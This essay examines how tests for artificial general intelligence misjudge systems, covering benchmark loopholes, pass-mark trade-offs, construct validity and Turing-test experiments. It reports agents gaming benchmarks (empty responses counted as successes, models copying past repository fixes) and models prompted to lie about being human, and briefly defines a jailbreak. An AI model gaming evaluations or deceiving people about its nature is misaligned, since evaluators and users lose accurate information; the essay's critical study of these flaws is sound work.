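# How tests for artificial general intelligence misjudge systems: loopholes, excessive strictness and the final verdict

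## How a test for general intelligence is made, and the two ways it can be wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of human ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They wanted a name for the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman". The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or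 in people.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Nobody can check such a claim until someone turns it into a test.

Psychologists call general intelligence a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a test has to measure through its effects. Operationalisation means turning a construct into tasks, a pass mark and a procedure for judging. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In the benchmark GSM8K, for instance, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are primary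 school word problems, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the key. Any list of tasks measures general intelligence much less directly than these word problems measure mathematical reasoning.

### From a loose claim to a verdict

To test the claim that a system is as generally capable as a person, someone has to choose tasks, set a pass mark, specify the conditions and name a judge.

The tester first chooses the tasks. Nobody can test everything a person can do, so the tester picks a sample and hopes it represents the rest. The easiest tasks to choose are those already available. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. They give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a high score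 on AIME problems does not predict how a system will do with awkward numbers. The chosen tasks can also make a test too strict. One old proposal was that a machine should walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A tester who uses that task to measure thinking will fail every system that lacks a body.

Testers then have to turn "as capable as a person" into a number. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the comparison allows. Google DeepMind's levels have the same gap. The paper graded systems against groups such as unskilled humans but, as Scientific American noted, gave no list of tasks and no way to establish the human score. Without these, two testers could reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

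Aguilera Briones examined such a case, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on level of capability, psychological profile or efficiency in learning new skills. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so another reader might score the claim differently, but it is hard to dispute that the result depends on the definition.

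The conditions are everything the tester decides about how the test is run: time, tools, the number of attempts, and the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or instructions. They can greatly change a system's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, the AGI Society reports. If the pass mark were 90% and the harness weren't specified, the same model could pass or fail. Less visible choices also affect scores. Some tests of customer-service systems use a language model to play the customer, and in research that Caban cites in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), swapping one simulated customer for another changed success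 rates by up to 9 percentage points.

The last part of a test is the judge, which may be a person, a panel or a rule that a computer applies. Rules are cheap, but they can produce absurd results. τ-bench tests agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools, on customer service. Its airline section includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returned only empty responses. The scoring rule counted these as successes on the requests it should have refused, and the agent passed 38% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model of the time, passed 35%. Human judges can disagree, and testers often don't measure how much. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of agents, and 26 gave no figure for how far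 the judges agreed beyond chance.

Faults at successive steps may also compound. Caban suggests multiplying the share of validity kept at each step, so a test that loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulated surroundings and 25% in the judging keeps at most 42% of it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and could not put a number on the judging factor for any of the benchmarks in the paper.

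### False passes and false fails

However many things can go wrong along the way, the final verdict can be wrong in only two ways.

| | System satisfies the criteria | System does not satisfy the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **System has general intelligence** | Correct pass | False fail |
| **System lacks general intelligence** | False pass | Correct fail |

A false pass often comes through a loophole, which is a way to satisfy the wording of a criterion without having the ability it is meant to test. Empty responses were a loophole in τ-bench. A false fail comes from a criterion that is too strict or irrelevant, such as making a pot of coffee.

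Examiners faced this problem long before AI. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, explain that a higher pass mark keeps out more people who deserve to fail but necessarily fails more people who deserve to pass. Suppose that general systems average 70 points on a test and other systems average 60, and that each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A pass mark of 65 fails 16% of the general systems and passes 16% of the others. Raising it to 70 lets through only about 2% of the others, but fails half of the general systems. Better tasks can reduce both errors by widening the gap between the groups. If the averages were 75 and 55, with the same spread, a pass mark of 65 would fail about 2% of the general systems and pass about 2% of the others.

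The bell curves depend on the assumption that an undeserving system scores lower than a deserving one, but a bad enough loophole can make this false. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without resolving a single task, so no pass mark would exclude that agent.

Real benchmarks often contain both errors. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in a piece of open-source software and runs hidden checks on the model's repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of checks required a function named "get_annotation", which is not mentioned in the problem description, so a correct repair without it would fail. Every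 leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce parts of the official answers or of the problem texts. This is a sign of contamination, which means that a system's training data included test material or close copies of it, giving the system an advantage on the test.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some checks were too strict, and others were so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. Two parallel reviews flagged 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 public tasks. A model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would therefore score between 66% and 73%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. At least about 8 percentage points of the top score, or 14 on the harsher review, therefore came from tasks that reviewers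 considered broken. Some models also exploited a loophole by copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after discovering this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing the faulty tasks and hiding the records would reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing the pass mark would fix none of these problems.

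### Several tests at once, and the first system to pass

Any one test may have a loophole, so a cautious tester uses a conjunctive criterion, which requires a system to pass every test on a list. This makes false passes less likely. If a non-general system has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about one chance in a thousand of passing them all.

That protection also makes the list more likely to reject general systems. Suppose a truly general system passes each of the ten tests independently with probability 0.95. It passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the list rejects about 40% of general systems even though each test alone rejects only 5%. To reduce the total to 5%, a general system would have to pass each test about 99.5% of the time.

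The alternative is compensatory scoring, in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Zieky and Perie imagine a candidate who needs 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra and scores 20 and 36. The candidate fails under a conjunctive rule but passes under a compensatory one, because the scores add up to the required 56. The right rule depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a test of English for foreign learners, the primer's example, excellent reading should not make up for an inability to speak. A claim of general intelligence is a claim about breadth, which favors the conjunctive rule, but people's abilities are uneven too, and a long enough list of required tests would fail many of them. Zieky and Perie also warn that the least reliable test on any such list controls who passes.

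For questions about the first system to pass, what matters is the chance that at least one non-general system passes. If ten such systems each have a 5% chance of passing, that probability is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty systems it is 92%. Developers release new versions often and can run each one many times, so the number of attempts is rarely small. As long as no general system exists, every pass is false, so a wager or forecasting question that closes at the first pass will close on a false one.

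All of these figures assume independence. But general systems may fail for a shared reason, such as a harness that garbles their answers on every test. The failures are then concentrated in fewer systems. In the extreme case, where each system passes all ten tests or fails all ten, the list rejects 5% of general systems instead of 40%. If a shared cause accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points, the list rejects about 21%. Correlation also weakens the protection against false passes, because a single loophole that works on all ten tests lets the even-chance system pass the list half the time instead of once in a thousand. If ten non-general systems are so similar that they all pass or all fail, the chance of a false "first" falls from 40% towards 5%.

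There is some evidence on how closely real tests correlate. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks for the same capability did. Ten capability tests may therefore provide much less than ten tests' worth of information. But the models ranged from tiny to very large, and strong models tend to beat weak ones on all kinds of tests. The arithmetic of a conjunctive criterion depends more narrowly on whether a general system that fails one test becomes more likely to fail the next, which can't be determined from a sample of such mixed strength.

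### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. The founding account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It addresses cases where no outside standard and no agreed body of content fully defines the quality being tested, and general intelligence in machines is one of these cases. The paper treats content validity and criterion validity as separate types. Later psychologists reclassified both as kinds of evidence for construct validity, and the usual list of such kinds now has three entries.

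Content evidence is about whether the tasks sample everything the test is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to score. For example, a set of written exams doesn't test whether a system can learn a job over several weeks.

Criterion evidence is agreement between a test's score and an outside standard, measured at the same time or later. A system that passes the bar exam, for example, should be able to do a lawyer's work, but David Rein, a computer scientist at the evaluation group METR, warned in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that there are few guarantees of this. The problem is harder for AGI, because there is no accepted standard to compare scores with. Psychologists once faced a similar problem. Cronbach and Meehl recall that Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won trust because children's scores tended to match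 their teachers' opinions, and that psychologists later came to trust the score over the teachers. A test of AGI could in principle start the same way, from rough agreement about clear cases, but Huang's and Gopnik's statements show how little agreement there is.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. Otherwise there is no reason to treat "mathematical reasoning" as a distinct capability. This check can expose a mislabelled test. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more closely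 with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item says that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may pick John because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

Discriminant evidence is hard to get for general intelligence, because a general ability should correlate with nearly every test of capability. But test scores should not depend on irrelevant features such as the scoring format. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Ten tests in one format could therefore measure skill at that format instead of general intelligence.

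Even a valid test may not stay valid. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems aim at it. AI developers have a strong incentive to aim at benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark.

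### What each error costs

No test eliminates both kinds of error, so someone has to decide which kind to tolerate. Zieky and Perie consider this a question of values, though sometimes an easy one. For an airline pilot's licence, passing an unqualified candidate is clearly worse than failing a qualified one.

The pass mark depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that the system is general, given the test result. Let F be the harm from a false pass and M the harm from a false fail. Declaring a pass does (1 − p) × F harm on average, and declaring a fail does p × M, so a pass is the better verdict when p is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 90% if a false pass is nine times as harmful as a false fail, and 10% if the reverse is true.

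The score alone does not give p, which also depends on how common general systems are among those that take the test. *Using ROC Analysis to Refine Cut Scores Following a Standard Setting Process*, a simulation study from educational testing, examines how the accuracy of a pass mark changes with this prevalence and with how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. In the invented test from earlier, with error rates of 16% and one general system in every hundred candidates, only about 5% of the systems that pass are general. With the improved tasks, the share rises to about 30%.

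One pass mark therefore cannot suit every purpose. In a forecasting contest, either error rewards the wrong forecasters, so the two errors are about equally bad and the mark belongs somewhere in the middle. Forecasters also need wording that lets them predict how the judge will rule, perhaps more than they need the ideal mark. A prize should have a high mark, because money awarded by mistake is gone for good, while an entrant who fails unfairly can usually try again. Setting the mark is harder for a contract under which rights or payments change when AGI arrives, because either error helps one party and hurts the other. The parties will disagree about which error is worse, so they need to agree on the mark and the judge before either of them knows the result.

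A safety trigger, which imposes precautions on any system that passes, needs a low pass mark. A false fail leaves a dangerous system without precautions, which is worse than the unnecessary precautions that follow a false pass. The test for a pilot's licence needs a high pass mark, also to prevent harm, because passing it gives permission instead of imposing restrictions. OpenAI uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. When measurements are used this way, a check that rejects correct code is a safety problem, because it makes a model look weaker than it is.

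## Turing-test experiments in which the set-up decides the result

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. By this standard, if interrogators take the man for the woman in 40% of games, a machine passes by fooling them in 40% of its own games.

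Many people instead remember Turing's guess, in the same paper, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026) that this was a forecast about computers around the year 2000, not part of the criterion.

Turing left most of the procedure open. He didn't say how many games to play, how to motivate the judges, or whether the machine could pretend to be a particular kind of person. He added in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues note in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). Experimenters have had to decide the rest, and their choices have produced opposite verdicts on very similar systems.

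### Eugene Goostman and the 30% mark

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test, in a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges held five-minute typed conversations with people and chatbots. To pass, a program had to fool 30% of the judges, a threshold the organisers took from Turing's forecast. Eugene fooled ten of them, or 33%, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

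The result was weak even by the contest's own standard. The blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that the same program had convinced 29.17% of judges at Bletchley Park two years earlier. Nobody called that result historic. With only 30 judges, the 95% confidence interval around Eugene's score runs from about 19% to 51%, so the contest could not show that the program's true rate was above 30%.

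The persona was a bigger problem, because it lowered what judges expected of the program. Eugene posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who wrote in English as a second language. A judge who noticed odd grammar, a gap in general knowledge or an answer that missed the point could put it down to the boy's age or his English. Joseph Bonneau, then a fellow at Princeton, called this "a big loophole" in a comment to Knibbs for *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*. He said that a program could pass just as easily by posing as an infant, or as a person who speaks only Bengali when the judges speak English. Bonneau proposed requiring the machine to imitate a literate adult with no language barrier.

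Large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of human text, made such tests far harder to dismiss. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online game called "Human or Not?" in a month. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and let some of them leave mid-game. Players were right 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when their partner was a bot, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). The bots passed if the pass mark is Turing's 70%, but failed if judges must do no better than guessing, because 60% over so many games is far too high to be explained by chance.

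Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object that players of "Human or Not?" saw only one conversation and had no real person to compare it with. Some of the humans also pretended to be bots for fun. The human baseline is another difficulty in single-chat tests, because judges do not always recognise people as human. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in an earlier single-chat study of GPT-4, judges correctly identified real people in only 66% of games. They took the model, with its best prompt, for a person in 49.7%, which is close to chance but well below the rate for humans.

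### Jones and Bergen's three-party games

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, avoided this difficulty by going back to three players. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators used a split screen to question a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

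The researchers tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts each. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system over the real person.

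| System | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Both models passed with the persona. With the plain prompt, both passed when online workers judged them but failed when students did. The students may have done better because they had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about campus life, though they were more accurate with almost every kind of question.

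GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, yet among the students it passed with the persona prompt and failed with the plain one. As a measure of general intelligence, the test therefore produced either a false pass with the persona prompt or a false fail with the plain one, depending on whether GPT-4.5 was generally intelligent.

Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines their result, because every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They therefore treat the persona as part of the system under test. That seems right if the claim is that machines can pass for people, but less convincing if it is about general ability, because some of the relevant ability belonged to the people who wrote the prompt. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than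 Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

The pass mark, "not significantly below 50%", is also easier to meet in a small study than in a large one. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of its 76 games against online workers, or 42%, which counted as a pass. The same 42% over 200 games would have been a fail. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that could fix this. A machine passes if the judge's chance of being right is at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a margin that the tester states in advance. The tester then has to show that the judges are close to guessing, which is harder with fewer games. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a machine that reduced judges to guessing would need about 155 games to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

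### ELIZA, and what the judges asked

A 50% win rate could also mean that the interrogators weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators choosing at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time. The actual interrogators did so 23% of the time, so they could at least detect a weak program.

Rahimov and colleagues instead take the judges' failure to spot a 1960s chatbot in almost a quarter of games as a sign that the test was badly designed. Jones and Bergen found that many of these judges thought ELIZA was human because it was unlike their idea of an AI. One thought no AI would be so rude. Some of the judges therefore weren't careless, but that doesn't make the test a better measure of intelligence, since ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a model that could write working software.

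The interrogators' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. The weather and human experiences were among the least useful topics, perhaps because the models were trained on so much text about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to override a model's instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore them). Few tried either. It isn't clear that these tricks caused the better results, since the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

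GPT-4.5's 73% is odd for a different reason, since a perfect imitation would win only half the time. An interrogator who always reversed their first impression would have been right in almost three games out of four, so the conversations did contain information about which witness was the machine. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never beat humans at this game, and that a score above 50% shows a flaw in the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. One person might beat another most of the time because of their personality or way of writing, and a machine can be more convincing than the average person without being identical to one. They also concede that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

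I doubt that either answer defends the test as a measure of intelligence. On both accounts, the score depends on how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, and Jones and Bergen accept this.

### Longer games and paid judges

Rahimov and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters by putting one model through two versions of the test. In the simple version, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, had a two-minute chat with a single partner, which was always the AI. In the enhanced version, the tester had five minutes and two chat windows, one with the AI and one with a human witness. Each participant kept to one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. The tester and the witness both doubled their base pay of $0.50 if the tester identified the AI correctly, so they were working together. The table shows how many testers got it right.

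| | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Model with a persona | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

With the persona, the model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one. Here too, the result depends on the pass mark. On the 70% reading of Turing, the plain model also passes the simple test, and the model with the persona fails the enhanced test by a single verdict. If passing requires judges to do no better than guessing, the plain model fails both tests.

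The experiment changed the time, the number of chats, the quiz and the pay at once, so it cannot show which of them helped. The second window may have mattered most. In a single chat, testers who tend to believe they are talking to a person will pass any machine, but with two windows they have to reject one candidate. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), against 405 billion for the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen used. The results are good evidence that the set-up can reverse a verdict, but they give little reason to think that a strong model would fail.

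Rahimov and colleagues also criticise Jones and Bergen for keeping conversations short, having people switch between roles and offering no reward for accuracy. Jones and Bergen have since run a 15-minute version, in which 205 online workers played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Both language models passed again. In the earlier five-minute games with online workers, LLaMa won 65% and ELIZA 27%, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but both drops could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen leave rewards and expert judges to future work.

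Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit entirely. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 games in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, imitated a person, and another 37 in which a man imitated a woman, which was the benchmark Turing had proposed. Interrogators identified the model in 36 games, or 97%, but correctly identified the man and the woman in only 16, or 43%. The model failed badly by Turing's own criterion because it fooled only one interrogator, compared with 21 for the men.

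They suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers had reported passes. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, while Jones and Bergen's had five minutes for two conversations. But in their own games they found no significant link between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict. This doesn't settle the matter, because interrogators stopped when they felt ready. Easy games end early, and we don't know what the same interrogators would have decided if a time limit had cut the hard ones short.

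The prompt may better explain the difference between the results. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to use formal language, write no more than two sentences and rarely ask questions, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of such personas, and compare the prompt from Jones and Bergen's earlier single-chat study, which made the model young, sassy and bad at maths, to Eugene Goostman. Jones and Bergen note that the experiments with detection rates above 90% used older models. Both criticisms are fair, and together they mean that the two results don't contradict each other, since the experiments differed in model, prompt, judges and time limit.

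### Newer models in 2026

A Finnish experiment suggests that giving judges more time is not enough to expose a good imitation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Instead, 17 of the 36 judges were right at the end, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

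The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, instead of writing a persona themselves. This partly answers the worry that the prompt's author deserves the credit. They did add one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer.

The judges' assumptions about machines misled them. In 23 rounds they cited colloquial language as proof that a writer was human, but they were right in only two. Language had been the most reliable clue in older versions of this game, in which people imitated members of other groups.

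This result calls for caution because the judges asked only about five questions each, even though the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The study also had no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could detect a machine at all. It was so small that 23 right judgments and 13 wrong ones would still have been a pass under the researchers' statistical test. Wellyanto and colleagues were more careful with a similar result. They built a system to imitate a member of their own team in front of friends and colleagues, who picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. Although that doesn't differ significantly from guessing, they treat it as only suggestive.

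Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested whether judges fail because the answers contain no clues or because the judges overlook them. More than 3,800 people compared pairs of short written answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The researchers measured sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing. People scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answers and 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's, so the newer model was harder to detect. But GPT-5 scored about 2 when it did the judging. A simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation told GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, so the answers did contain clues, which most people missed.

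The wording of the question mattered too. People's sensitivity was 0.77 when they were asked to pick GPT-5's answer but 0.27 when they were asked to pick the human's, although the two tasks are logically the same. They judged single answers, so the effect may not carry over to conversations like those in Jones and Bergen's test, where interrogators were asked to pick the human. If it does, a tester could make a machine more likely to pass by asking the question that way.

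Replacing human judges with AI ones would not necessarily make a test stricter. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken conversations were 73% accurate, while nine AI models averaged 45%. A pass shows only that a particular model passed with a particular judge. GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 are both older than GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Huang's announcement.

### Machines that know too much

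The Turing test can produce false passes, but a capable machine can also fail it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that a machine may fail because it thinks very differently from humans. Turing therefore offered his game only as a sufficient condition for intelligence. On this view, a failed test does not show that general intelligence has not arrived.

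In practice a machine has to hide much of what it can do to pass. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish experiment told the model that its aim was not to seem intelligent or helpful, and advised it against giving balanced arguments or understanding things too quickly. In Jones and Bergen's games, ignorance was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. A system that answered hard questions in law, chemistry and Finnish grammar would therefore give itself away.

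An honest machine does even worse, because it fails as soon as somebody asks whether it is a machine. The human witness only has to tell the truth, but for the models the test is, in Jones's words, "a game about lying". Temtsin and colleagues asked candidate systems whether they were machines before the experiment began, and disqualified any that said yes.

Stricter judging does not remove this error. Experts with more time and better questions would catch more weak programs, but they would also have more chances to notice that a strong one knows too much. Turing's paper suggests a partial remedy. As Jones and Bergen point out, in some passages he seems to have both the machine and a man pretend to be a woman, so both witnesses have to deceive. This would remove the human's advantage of being able to answer honestly, but a machine that would not lie would still fail.

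## Three rulebooks for a strict Turing test: the Loebner silver medal, the Kurzweil–Kapor wager and Barnett's forecasting question

The obvious ways to fix a five-minute test are to give the judges more time and choose them more carefully. Three detailed sets of rules try to do this. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered a silver medal in the yearly chatbot contest named after him. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on rules for a bet in 2002. Matthew Barnett, who has written several questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, defined a "long, informed, adversarial" test in 2022. All three compare the machine with foils, the people who take part alongside it.

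| | Loebner silver medal | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Four | Three | Any number, all experts on AI |
| Foils | Four | Three | Any number, all experts on AI |
| Questioning | About 25 minutes for a program and a foil together | Two hours for each candidate | At least two hours |
| Pass mark | Two judges prefer the program to a foil | Two judges call the machine human, and its median rank at least equals that of two foils | Half the judges rate the machine more human than a fifth of the foils |
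| Who decides | The organisers | A committee of three | Metaculus administrators |

One way to compare the pass marks is to imagine a flawless imitator, a machine so like the human foils that judges can only guess. Such a machine should nearly always pass a good test of imitation. The calculations below assume that judges guess independently.

### The Loebner silver medal

Loebner set out his rules for one contest in *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (2005). Each judge met all four programs, each alongside a different human foil, and divided 100 points between the two according to how human they seemed, with no ties allowed. A program would win the silver medal and $25,000 if at least two of the four judges scored it above a foil. Loebner believed a program deserved the medal if two judges had independently found it more human than two different people.

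A flawless imitator has an even chance of being preferred in each of these comparisons. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, one has no judge preferring the machine and four have exactly one, so the other 11 win the medal. The imitator therefore passes with probability 11/16, or 69%, and fails almost a third of the time by chance.

More judges would not solve this, because the pass mark equals a flawless imitator's average score. With 100 judges and a pass mark of 50, the imitator's chance of passing would fall to 54%. The pass mark, as a share of the panel, has to fall as the panel grows. If a program needed to fool only 40 of 100 judges, a flawless imitator would pass 98% of the time, while a program that fooled 30% of judges would pass about 2% of the time. Under Loebner's rule, the weaker program wins the medal 35% of the time.

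With lenient judges, even ELIZA could have won the silver medal. At its 23% win rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment, it would win the medal in 23% of contests, and probably at least once in ten years. GPT-4.5, which had a 73% win rate with its persona, would have a 94% chance of the medal. Under this rule, a machine that judges find more human than real people has a better chance than a perfect copy of a person.

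The judges in Loebner's contest were much harder to fool. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) describes a final whose panel included a professor of AI and a technology journalist. All four judges met all four programs and identified the machine every time. The chance of getting all 16 right by guessing is 1 in 65,536. Four school pupils then acted as judges, with ten minutes for each round, and also made no mistakes.

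The programs were also weak. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains the candidates' answers to a fixed list of questions. When asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, one program replied "really, tell me more." The judges didn't need to guess against such opponents, so the medal's unfairness to a flawless imitator never mattered.

The phrase "Loebner silver" also covers several different tests. The organisers of the first contest, in 1991, limited the topic and tone of the conversations to give the computers a chance, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* by Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who was one of the referees. The 2006 rules gave judges 27 minutes with each pair. In 2008 the organisers cut this to five because they felt that machines were not ready for more than twenty, according to Shah (2009), who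 was one of them. The chatbot Elbot fooled three of the 12 judges that year. From 2010 the judges had 25 minutes.

Elbot could not have won the silver medal in a five-minute test anyway, if IOL's *UK university holds AI test* was right that the medal required a longer contest. Accounts of the $100,000 prize differ too. The International Herald Tribune (2001) described it as the reward for a program that could also sound and look like a person, while the BBC reported in 2015 that a bot would win it, and end the competition, by fooling half the judges.

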